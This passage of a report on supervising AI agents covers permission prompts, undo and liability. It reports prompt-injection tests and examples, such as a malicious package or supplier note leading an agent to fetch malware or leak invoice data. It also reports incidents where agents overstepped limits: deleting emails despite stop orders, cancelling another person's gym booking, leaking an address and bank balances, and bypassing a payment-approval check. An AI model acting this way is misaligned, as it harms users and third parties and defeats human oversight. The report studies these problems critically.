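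Deliberate attacks are a separate danger. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to hide malicious instructions in content that the agent would read, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Auto mode explains little of this result, because the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even with permission checks switched off. Anthropic also commissioned Apollo Research to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic used some of the results to improve the reviewer, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

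Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that automated review is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the results on attacks. He gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download a second, malicious package before running the tests. Each step looks like normal work, and he doesn't see how any reviewer would catch it. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do damage. OpenAI does this when it restricts a dot's unprompted research to reading.

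Anthropic still tells users to review Claude's actions before high-stakes changes to live systems, and concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. A study in which people missed 86% of dangerous commands casts doubt on this advice. The advice makes more sense if a person who reviews three important requests a day pays more attention than one who reviews three hundred. The fall from 17% to 5% supports that idea, but 17% is still low, and the study didn't test people who had chosen to be careful.

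Customers described in Vorwerck also keep some decisions for themselves that have little to do with technical danger. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails, because he doesn't like Claude acting for him when he communicates with other people. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, checks Claude's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. Anthropic selected these customers, so their examples don't show how common such habits are.

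### Everyday requests

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested approval on tasks closer to a personal assistant's. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were needed for the user's goals and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

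One group approved or denied each action. A second group had an automated reviewer that let 8 actions through and passed the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 unrequested ones. The third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Time spent, including setup |
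|---|---|---|---|
| Participant, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Automated reviewer, then participant | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Participant's standing rules, then participant | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

These participants did far better than the programmers' testers. The prompts described each action in plain language, the session took about eleven minutes, and more than a third of the requests were for actions nobody had asked for, which gave participants constant reason to stay alert. The low catch rate for coding commands therefore does not reflect a fixed limit on human attention.

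The weak result for standing rules is more surprising, since writing rules in advance should give users more control. But participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and they usually said yes when asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when the assistant asked, and the other 15 went ahead under an "allow" rule.

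Yan can't explain why people with rules approved more. Those who felt strongly about a category could set it to "never", so the remaining prompts went to people with weaker objections. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rule-setters let through about 60% of all unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that judged each one. Perhaps a request seems safer to people who believe their rules have already filtered it.

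An unrequested action isn't always a mistake. Of the participants who judged every action, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and many may have been glad of it. It is more worrying that some rule-setters contradicted themselves. Before the simulation, they had said how the assistant should handle particular actions. In 56 cases, a rule-setter was later asked to approve an unrequested action they had said the assistant should never take, and in 24 of those they approved it. The rule-setters still rated their control as high, as did the other two groups.

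No real money or messages were at stake. Yan assigned the late recruits only to the standing-rules group, but the result was similar without them. People may also have chosen "ask" because the four categories were so broad that "never spend money" would have blocked the ride to the airport as well as the lounge pass. That doesn't explain why 23 of 35 people chose to decide case by case about private information, which nothing in the simulated day required.

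### Permission to share data

Requests for data, such as a request to read a private message, are hard to judge for a different reason than requests for action. People often don't know what data a task requires. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant by deciding which personal data it could share with other services. A quarter of the permission questions included data that the task didn't need, and every question came with a warning that the assistant or the services might collect too much.

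People shared unneeded data much more often than they withheld needed data, and nobody gave the right permissions throughout. When people believed an unneeded item was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that many users believe an agent even when it is wrong. But lack of knowledge isn't the only problem, because people still shared items they correctly judged unnecessary in more than a third of cases.

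Participants were more careful with data they recognised as sensitive, sometimes too careful. They withheld passport details in 54% of cases, although some bookings require them. But they overshared "workspace name", a harmless-sounding item whose purpose few people would know, 89% of the time. People seem to judge a request more by how private the data sounds than by whether the task needs it.

Wu and colleagues then trained a model to predict each person's choices, so that an assistant could ask less often. The model was right 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time in the quarter of cases where it was most confident. An assistant that relied only on those confident predictions would still leave the other three-quarters of cases to the user. Even a few earlier decisions from the same person noticeably improved the model's predictions.

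That accuracy measures agreement with what users chose. Since users often overshare, a model that predicted their choices perfectly would overshare too. The model also wrongly predicted permission in about 15% of the cases where people had chosen "never share", so an assistant that acted on its predictions would disclose data those users had explicitly refused to share.

### Fewer prompts, whole plans and clearer previews

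Yan's experiment gives limited support at best to the idea that asking people less often preserves their attention and helps them review better. The automated reviewer cut prompts from 18 to 10 and removed only harmless ones, but people blocked no more of the unrequested actions than when they answered all 18. The session may have been too short for fatigue to build up, so fewer prompts could still help over weeks of use.

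*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated agents under attack and assumed that each prompt makes the next careless approval more likely. Under that assumption, reducing the number of prompts helps only if the remaining ones are important. Asking only about payment amounts and new recipients let 31% of attacks succeed, mostly through actions that no longer needed approval. One attack, in which the agent split a payment into small pieces, worked every time unless the user had also set a limit on the total. A spending rule for a personal assistant should probably limit both each purchase and the weekly total.

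Narrower permissions can replace some prompts without letting the assistant act without limits. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a tool that lets users approve a type of action within set limits, such as sending email only to addresses at their own company. People granted such limited permissions 3.5 times as often with the tool as with ordinary prompts. With that option, Robb could have let the assistant keep replying to buyers without sharing his address.

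Another remedy is to have users approve the plan instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, lists the coding agent Devin among the systems that do this. It also finds that plans give users far more information to base a decision on than the usual prompt, a single line showing a raw command. Together with the 39% rejection rate, this suggests that people engage with plans, but it doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous one.

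A plan also can't cover what the agent hasn't discovered yet. In Trinh and colleagues' tests, most missing details became visible only after work had begun. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* complained that agents did more than asked while staying within their permissions. These agents also tended to look for another way to do the task after a refusal. If someone denies an assistant access to their photos because they don't want a birthday slideshow, it may make one from pictures on social media instead.

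Clearer previews have the most direct experimental support. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines requests that look harmless until the reader knows what came before. In its main example, a user wants the assistant to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Malicious text in a supplier's note leads the assistant to copy the full invoice data into a file. The assistant then asks to send that file to the auditor, and both the recipient and the file name look fine.

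Eighty volunteers judged 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. They saw one of four screens: a short description, the exact details of the action, a full log with the user's original instructions, or a summary of the consequences. The summary contained the same facts as the log but connected them in statements such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows."

| What people saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
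|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log and original instructions | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Summary of consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. People did better with the summary than with the log by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so the difference may be due to chance. When violations depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people did equally badly with both screens, approving 7 of 30 unsafe requests on each. The summaries were also deliberately made correct. In a separate test, the software meant to produce them detected 89.2% of violations, and users would get no warning about the rest.

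People who used the summary rated the work as much more demanding than those who saw only the short description, and they took twice as long. At that rate, a hundred requests would take about 55 minutes to review instead of 27. Few people would spend that long each day supervising an assistant meant to save them time, so a detailed preview is practical mainly for the few actions that could do real harm.

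## Interrupting an assistant, undoing its actions and answering for them

Few people will study a preview of every email an assistant is about to archive, so users have to supervise most of its work by watching what it does and stepping in when something goes wrong. This works only if they notice the problem, understand it, can intervene in time and can have the effect reversed.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar list from Sterz and colleagues that covers more of the supervisor's character. The supervisor needs an adequate understanding of the system, the self-control to act on their own judgement, the power to intervene effectively, and intentions that match the purpose of the oversight. The list doesn't mention the ability to undo actions, which users of a personal assistant need because they often learn about an action only after the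 assistant has taken it.

### Clearing an inbox

Suppose an assistant works through a crowded inbox overnight and makes three mistakes.

| What the user needs | It archives an unpaid bill | It deletes an old contract | It accepts an invitation by email |
|---|---|---|---|
| To notice | A reminder arrives | A dispute begins, perhaps years later | The host replies |
| To understand | Easy once the user finds the bill | Hard if the user has forgotten what the contract said | Easy, because the sent message survives |
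| To intervene in time | Before the payment date | Before the mail service empties the trash | Within seconds, if the service delays outgoing mail |
| To reverse the effect | Move the bill back and pay it, perhaps with a late fee | Restore it, or ask the other party for a copy | Apologise to the host |

An undo button reverses an assistant's action but not its consequences. This is true even of archiving, which seems the safest of the three because the email still exists. If the assistant archives a bill before the user sees it, the user has no reason to look for it, and moving it back to the inbox doesn't cancel the late fee.

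The earlier comparison of acting and asking can include the chance that the user notices a mistake too late. Suppose an unwanted action causes a loss of 0.2 if the user undoes it and 4 if they don't, and a question causes a loss of 0.1. If the user always notices in time, the assistant should act without asking once it is more than 50% sure that the user wants the action. If the user notices nine mistakes in ten in time, the average loss from an unwanted action rises to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.58, and the threshold rises to 1 − 0.1/0.58, or about 83%. If they notice half, the threshold is about 95%. An assistant that relies on undo should therefore report what it has done where the user will look.

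Stopping an assistant can also do harm if it is halfway through a task. If an assistant changing a traveller's flight is stopped after cancelling the old one but before booking the new one, the traveller has no flight. A good stop control would show which steps the assistant has finished and offer to reverse them.

### Why supervisors lose track

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why supervising a machine can be harder than doing its job. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator. The operator therefore gets the hardest interventions, including rare emergencies that nobody knew how to program for. But the operator now spends the day on tiring monitoring instead of the everyday work that would prepare them to intervene. Bainbridge concluded that operators need more training after automation than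 before it.

Someone who sorts their own email learns, without trying, which suppliers write to them and what their invoices look like. After a year with an assistant, that person may see only the doubtful cases. When the assistant asks whether a strange invoice is genuine, they have not seen an ordinary one for months to compare it with.

This user has lost what researchers call situation awareness, a grasp of what is happening, what it implies and what is likely to come next. Endsley and Kiris tested the effect in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). People worked on a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules, until the system failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. People lost less awareness when they kept more control over the task. Endsley and Kiris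 thought the loss occurred mainly because people went from actively working on a problem to passively receiving answers.

A fatal crash in 2018 shows how little time a supervisor may have. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel of a self-driving test car to take over if needed. According to Chiodo and colleagues, who draw on the official accident report, the car had driven itself for 19 minutes without needing her to do anything. It detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but misclassified her several times, and it warned the operator only 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down for about six seconds. She might have seen the pedestrian herself if she had been watching the road, but the warning came too late for anyone to rely on.

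People rarely have to react to an email within a second, and they know their own affairs better than a test driver knows a car's software. But the test driver's job was to watch the road, while people usually hand their inbox to an assistant so they can think about something else. The assistant can delete a lot of email before they look at their phone.

### What experienced users do

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that new users of Claude Code let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to more than 40% by their 750th session. Interruptions also increased with experience, from 5% of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops) among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

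Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. Beginners rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when they see a problem. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical, noting that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting. That needn't be a bad sign, since the median turn lasts about 45 seconds and many turns may contain nothing to correct.

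The reasons for interrupting matter more than the rate. In 32% of a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7% because they had received enough help to continue alone. If the 32% share also holds for experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in only about 3% of turns.

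Neither figure shows whether supervision gets better, which would require counting the harmful actions that beginners and experts each let through. Experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder projects, as Anthropic acknowledges, and people unhappy with the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session. The two trends may also describe different sessions, since experienced users still approve actions manually in more than half of theirs.

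Some of the decline in supervision may be justified, because a person has less to correct when the agent makes fewer mistakes. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But when people used its models through other companies' software, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on complex ones, which are harder to follow.

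The same study estimated that 0.8% of actions were irreversible, or about 8,000 in a sample of almost a million. A Claude model classified the actions, and nearly half of them were in software engineering, where people can test a result and often restore an earlier version. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, which is routine work for a personal assistant. The share would presumably be higher for an agent that mostly writes to people and books tables.

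Anthropic could study only its own models, and it warns that people may use other companies' agents differently. It still advises lawmakers not to require approval of every action, but to ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from such a rule, although Baum and Laux reached a similar view of oversight in a different way. The rule is also demanding, because an agent whose stop button doesn't work would fail it however closely the user watches.

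### When assistants exceeded their users' wishes

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she approved. The routine had worked on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, but on her real inbox the agent began deleting emails.

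Yue noticed within minutes. In the screenshot Willison (2026) describes, she asks at 6:00 pm what is going on and sends three orders to stop by 6:03, but the agent carries on. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. She later explained that her inbox was so large that the software condensed its record of the conversation and lost her instruction. A limit on the agent's access to the mailbox would not have been lost this way.

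Tom's Hardware reports that readers told Yue OpenClaw had a built-in command, a plain "stop" message. If they were right, "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" may have failed because they contained extra words. People in a hurry don't check the manual for the exact phrase, so an emergency control should accept anything that plainly means stop. The commands in the screenshot moved emails to the trash, so Yue probably had some time to restore them, though she would have had to sort out which ones she wanted.

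In the Australian case, the user could stop the agent but could not undo what it had done to someone else. Business Today's *AI assistant hacks gym booking system in first known Australian autonomous cyberattack* retells an ABC report about a Melbourne man identified as Andrew, who used OpenClaw with a Claude model to book a morning gym class. The agent booked classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him up. It cancelled the place of the person at the top of the list, which moved Andrew to third. When he asked it to put the other person back, it said it couldn't.

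Andrew had asked whether something was possible, and the agent did it. He could still tell the gym, and its staff could presumably restore the place. But the other customer had no assistant to question and may not have known why the place was gone. Australia's cyber-security agency, ASD (2026), responded by advising people to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to review and approve what they do, particularly when other people may be affected. That advice fits the case, though almost anyone would have thought booking a gym class was low-risk.

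Other people sometimes discover a problem before the user does. Matt Robb found out that his Muse assistant had given out his home address on Facebook Marketplace because a buyer arrived at his house late at night. Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) adds that Muse replied "Yep, I'm here!" when the buyer turned up. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great—until they share your bank statement* reports that Shane Mac, who runs a startup, learned from an employee that his Grok Bot had posted his bank balances to the company's Slack. The agent's read-only access to his accounts protected his money but not his privacy. Mac could ask for the message to be deleted, but his colleagues would still remember it. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told the Los Angeles Times that there is likewise "no taking back" data an agent has already seen.

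Mint reports that an assistant made by the startup Instinct booked Annica Benning, who works in communications, a restaurant table in New York, although it knew she had other plans that evening. She had it cancel the booking, and the restaurant agreed to waive a no-show fee of $50 a head. Another time, she asked it to suggest alternatives to a swimsuit she had returned, and it bought a bikini. The assistant normally sent her a link to approve card payments, but it bought the bikini with store credit, which bypassed that check. She couldn't cancel the order but hoped to return the bikini. In both cases, reversing the mistake depended on the restaurant or retailer as well as on the assistant.

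### Who has to honour a purchase or a promise

Besides revealing an address, Robb's assistant accepted an offer for his keyboard and arranged a pickup, and the buyer had good reason to believe that Robb had agreed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, provides that electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed their actions. A seller in one of those states could not get out of a sale merely by proving that he never read the messages.

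The Act was written long before software could interpret a loose request such as "sell my keyboard", and it leaves room for argument about what the seller authorised and what the buyer could reasonably believe. Businesses face similar questions elsewhere. The law firm Mallesons lists contract, consumer protection, privacy and negligence among the existing Australian laws that apply to AI agents, even without legislation specific to them.

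In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about claiming a reduced fare after a death in the family. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told the passenger. The tribunal disagreed because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

The Air Canada case gives more support to holding a shop responsible for its own shopping assistant than to holding a customer responsible for an assistant that shops for them. Air Canada chose what to put on its website and could test it before passengers relied on it, but someone who subscribes to a personal assistant can't inspect the model, and its maker may change it overnight.

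Target has instead tried to make customers responsible for its assistant's mistakes. Tech Newsday's *Target says customers are liable for purchases by its AI assistant* (2026) reports that since March, the retailer's terms have treated orders placed by its Gemini-powered assistant as authorised by the customer, even when the assistant gets them wrong. In the same terms, Target declines to guarantee that the assistant will do what the customer intends. A spokesperson said that customers could still return or exchange the goods under the usual policy, according to TechSpot. That would help someone with an unwanted kettle, but not someone with a non-refundable ticket or a meal that has already arrived.

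Paying by card may not help either. Card rules usually protect customers against unauthorised spending, but an assistant's mistake is not clearly either a theft or an ordinary purchase. Aaron Painter, who heads the identity-verification company Nametag, says in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* that banks treat a purchase as the customer's responsibility if the customer authorised the AI to act. Painter's company stands to gain from stricter identity checks, but checking the cardholder's identity would not have caught most of the mistakes described here, since the right person was using the assistant. Kiplinger names American Express as the only card provider with protection against incorrect AI purchases. It also suggests giving an agent a separate account with a small balance, which limits the loss whatever the bank decides.

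In New Zealand, Amanda Williamson, an AI director at Deloitte, asked Perplexity's agent to order ingredients for a pavlova and assumed it would check the final basket with her. Instead, according to NZ Herald's *Should you trust an AI agent to buy your shopping*, the agent went straight to payment with a card she had saved at the supermarket. The order failed only because the card had expired. Williamson had given the agent some authority by asking for the ingredients, but she had not agreed to the products or the price.

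One interviewee told Fortune (2026) in June that liability for unintended purchases was "wide open" and that companies were negotiating it among themselves. Another expected shoppers to complain to the shop regardless of its terms, and a shop that wants to keep a loyal customer may well refund the purchase. Customers who rarely buy there, or who deal with a firm that has no such incentive, would have less bargaining power.

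### Records of what the user allowed

Better records could settle some of these disputes. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, creates a record, called a mandate, of the limits a user approved and what each party to the transaction saw. If the protocol also covered store credit, a mandate could show that Benning had never approved the bikini.

A mandate could also count against the user. For the €290 ticket to the wrong city, it would show a limit of €300, so the shop could prove that the assistant had permission to spend the money, although the traveller never wanted to go there. To help the traveller, the mandate would have to include the destination and dates as well as the price, and preferably the original request.

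Investigators also have to connect the record to the right assistant. An August article in Fortune (2026) explains that a retailer may recognise the company behind an agent but not the individual agent, while the payment service may use a different label for the same customer. Matching these labels identifies the transaction, but someone still has to establish what the user allowed. According to News Arena, AP2 doesn't specify how long companies must keep the evidence, how anyone can retrieve it, or who bears the loss. A user who discovers a mistake after six months may find that the evidence is gone.

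### Blaming the nearest person

The Uber operator faced all the criminal liability for the crash, although Chiodo and colleagues describe a car that could not classify a pedestrian who was crossing the road outside a marked crossing, a late warning and a poor safety culture at the company. They call people in her position "moral crumple zones", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people who take the blame for a failure and so protect the technology, and the company behind it, from scrutiny. The term refers to the part of a car that takes the force of a collision to protect the passengers.

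The operator was partly to blame, because she was looking away from the road she was supposed to be watching. But the company had given her a task that people do badly, and her inattention explains only part of the crash. Blaming her alone would leave the late warning unfixed for the next driver.

Users of personal assistants often take the blame without anyone asking them to. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Yue called her experience a "rookie mistake". She had moved from a small test to her whole inbox too quickly, but she had also given a clear instruction, which the software lost. If a director of alignment research can make this mistake, a warning to be careful is unlikely to protect everyone else.

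There is still a strong argument for naming someone responsible. If everyone with a small part in a failure can blame someone else, the injured person gets nothing. The gym customer who lost a place needs a person or company to complain to, and can't be expected to work out which part of an AI system failed. Kate Crawford, a researcher at the University of Southern California, warned at the conference Ahmed attended that companies practise "accountability laundering" when they say the algorithm was responsible. She wants an audit that traces the whole process and identifies who has to answer for it.

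Chiodo and colleagues propose matching responsibility to what the person could affect. Using route planning as an example, they distinguish between a person who can only let a system continue or stop it (a driver who can accept or reject one route), one who makes a single choice at the end (a driver who picks from several routes), and one who can influence the process throughout (a driver who says "I want to visit my sibling" and works out the journey with the software). A person who can only stop a system should not have to answer for everything it did before then.

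They acknowledge that involving people more, as they propose, gives them more influence over the result but makes it harder to work out whose contribution caused a mistake, even with a complete log. This is because the user's answers change what the software does next, and its questions affect how the user answers. For example, an assistant that has discussed a holiday with its user for an hour may book the wrong week because of something either of them wrote at the start.

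For such cases, Chiodo and colleagues look to English law on asbestos. Some workers developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos, and nobody could show which exposure had caused it. In 2006, the House of Lords held each employer liable for damages in proportion to its share of the exposure. Courts could similarly divide liability for an AI system's failure between the user, the company that sells the assistant and the developer of the model.

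Proportional shares are fair to those who pay but can be hard on the victim, who must pursue each of them and loses a share whenever one has gone out of business. Parliament reversed the ruling for mesothelioma within months, making each responsible employer liable for the full amount and allowing it to recover contributions from the others. That arrangement seems better suited to personal assistants, because the injured person can claim from one party without anyone having to decide that this party was most at fault.

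In the gym case, the gym could restore the lost place and then take the matter up with Andrew. He might reasonably owe the other customer an apology, since he asked about moving up the list and chose to give an agent access to his account. He could in turn complain to whoever supplied his assistant, but OpenClaw is open-source software, so there may be no company to complain to. Target's customers know which company supplied the assistant, but its terms leave them with the loss unless they can return the goods.

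## How AI advice shapes the decisions people make

When an assistant only gives advice, nothing happens until the user decides, but the assistant can still influence the decision. Suppose the traveller to Lisbon asks whether to buy travel insurance. The assistant chooses which policies and exclusions to mention, and describes the premium either as "only €18" or as another 6% on a €300 ticket. It marks one policy as recommended, so the traveller gets that one unless they object. Then it drafts a message to the friend explaining why this policy is the best. The traveller could disagree at any of these points, but experiments suggest that people often don't.

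### Automation bias before chatbots

Psychologists studied this kind of influence long before people could ask chatbots for advice. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do a simulated flight task, some using only gauges and others also using a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce a problem, the students using it often missed what the others saw on the gauges, which researchers call an omission error. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, many followed it even though the gauges contradicted it, which researchers call a commission error.

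Pilots in a flight simulator can check advice against the gauges, but many questions people ask an assistant offer no such check. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one answer. These participants were more likely to favour that answer in their writing and in a survey afterwards. The assistant influenced them by suggesting the next few words, without having to argue for a position.

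An AI suggestion can also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes five experiments with 3,132 people, which Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro released in July 2026. Participants answered hard questions and could always say "I don't know". People who saw the AI's suggestions, which were deliberately wrong, gave more answers, but their accuracy fell to about a third of the level without AI and their confidence nearly doubled.

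Because every suggestion was wrong, these experiments show what happens when an assistant invents an answer, but they can't show whether people gain or lose from ordinary advice. A traveller who doesn't know whether an expired identity card is valid for the flight would normally check with the airline, but may not bother after reading a confident "yes".

### Choosing the facts

An assistant can mislead users by choosing which true facts to show them. If someone asks whether they can afford a car, the assistant might give their average spending over the last three months or the last twelve, and might include or leave out the cost of a boiler repair. Each average is accurate, but they could lead the user to different answers.

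*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) tested whether AI agents choose analyses in line with what they already believe. The researchers gave agents different prior beliefs and had them analyse data. Agents with different beliefs tried different analyses and tended to select a final one that agreed with their initial belief. Human analysts can do the same, but an agent can run many plausible analyses quickly and cheaply. A person who receives only the final analysis can't tell how many others the agent rejected.

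That experiment had no human decision-makers, so it shows how an agent might select the facts but not how people would respond. An Anthropic study from October 2026 tested people's responses.

### Fifty analysts and a hidden coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) questions the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin describe the full study, a randomised trial with practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what caused what. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 61 analysts took part. Fifty worked with Claude Code, and eleven chose to work without an agent.

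The analysts evaluated a farm advice service for a fictional cooperative called Greenfields. Farms joined the service voluntarily, and the cooperative subsidised it. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that the board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4% before extending the service to every farm. Each analyst had to estimate the gain and then recommend extending or ending the service.

To produce an estimate, the analysts had to make four decisions about method, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options, and Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the share of analysts who chose the option their AI agent favoured.

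| Decision | Options | Chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per amount spent on running the farm | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | By how much each produces, or all equally | 90% |
| How to compare farms | By their level of productivity after adjustments, or by how it changed over time | 82% |
| Which farms to assess | All the cooperative's members, or only those enrolled in the service | 81% |

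How farms are weighted can change how successful the advice service looks. If the advice helped small farms a lot and large farms hardly at all, the service would look successful if every farm counted equally, but much less so if large farms counted for more. Both weightings are valid, and the choice depends on whether the cooperative cares more about the typical member or the total harvest.

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option without distorting the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that none of the analysts guessed that the agent had these instructions.

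On average, analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Herdagdelen and colleagues also report that analysts chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. If nobody deliberately opposed the agent, the agent's preference determined about 72% of the decisions. In the other 28%, the analyst would have chosen the same option either way, and half of those choices matched the agent's by chance, which brings the total to 86%.

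### How the agent influenced them

KIberblick reports that in 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, the tendency for the first number or proposal in a discussion to pull later ones towards it. Many analysts probably had not yet formed an opinion, so the agent did not have to change their minds.

In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent's preference then acted like a default and went into the analysis unless somebody objected. The agent's framing also influenced decisions. Herdagdelen and colleagues attribute the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option", and the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other.

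Forming an opinion first made analysts somewhat less likely to be swayed by the agent. According to Mediafax, they still switched 60% of the time when the agent argued against their position, compared with 6% when it agreed. These figures probably come from only a few dozen decisions, because the agent had spoken first in most of the others.

In their explanations after the task, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. According to Obozrevatel, the agent had influenced this 52% about as much as those who gave it more credit.

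Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. That seems right, but the 15% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. People asked to justify a statistical method normally explain its merits, not who suggested it. An analyst who learned the method from a textbook wouldn't mention the textbook either. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along with the advice.

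The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended an extension, compared with 36% when it favoured ending the service. The difference could be due to chance, since the p-value in the main planned analysis was 0.069, above the usual limit of 0.05. TecnoAndroid notes that the p-value was 0.037 in a simpler analysis that did not adjust for participants' characteristics.

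By that stage, the analysts had an estimate to compare with the board's target, which left less room for argument. But the agent had already influenced the estimate. In an exploratory analysis, the options the agent had favoured were enough on their own to predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An assistant that never recommends a holiday can similarly affect the choice by deciding whether to compare hotels by price per night or by total cost including transport.

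### What following the agent means

Both options were reasonable, so accepting the agent's choice can't be called a mistake, and the 86% isn't an error rate. TecnoAndroid argues that people can follow a convincing and methodologically sound argument without giving up their intellectual independence. That is true of any single analyst, but if most would have accepted the opposite argument just as readily, their own judgement contributed little to the choice, even when they sincerely agreed with it.

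Ordinary agents may push less hard than these did, because these had hidden instructions to take sides. But ordinary agents do have preferences. When the researchers ran the agent without those instructions, it made the same five choices in 91% of runs. IT之家 reports the researchers' warning that many teams using one model could produce a false consensus. The coin flips made the agents' preferences cancel out across the group, but a preference built into a popular model would push everyone the same way. Ten research teams might then agree because they all used the same assistant, and a reader would mistake their agreement for ten independent confirmations.

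The analysts worked on one task with artificial data in a field that was new to them, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in data analysis. The researchers registered their plan for analysing the results after 17 participants had started. These are reasons to doubt that the 86% figure applies elsewhere, but they can hardly account for a difference of 72 points. Anthropic also had less commercial interest in this result than in showing that its software is better than people at reviewing commands.

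Among Anthropic's analysts, the more experienced were not reliably less influenced by the AI, but a group of 50 is too small to rule out a moderate benefit from experience. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on AI investment advice, found such a benefit in an exploratory analysis, where the 152 less experienced participants moved further towards the AI's view than the 88 more experienced ones. Perhaps knowing the subject helps more than knowing the method. The investors were judging investments, while Anthropic's analysts knew statistics but had no particular knowledge of farms.

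### Advice about personal decisions

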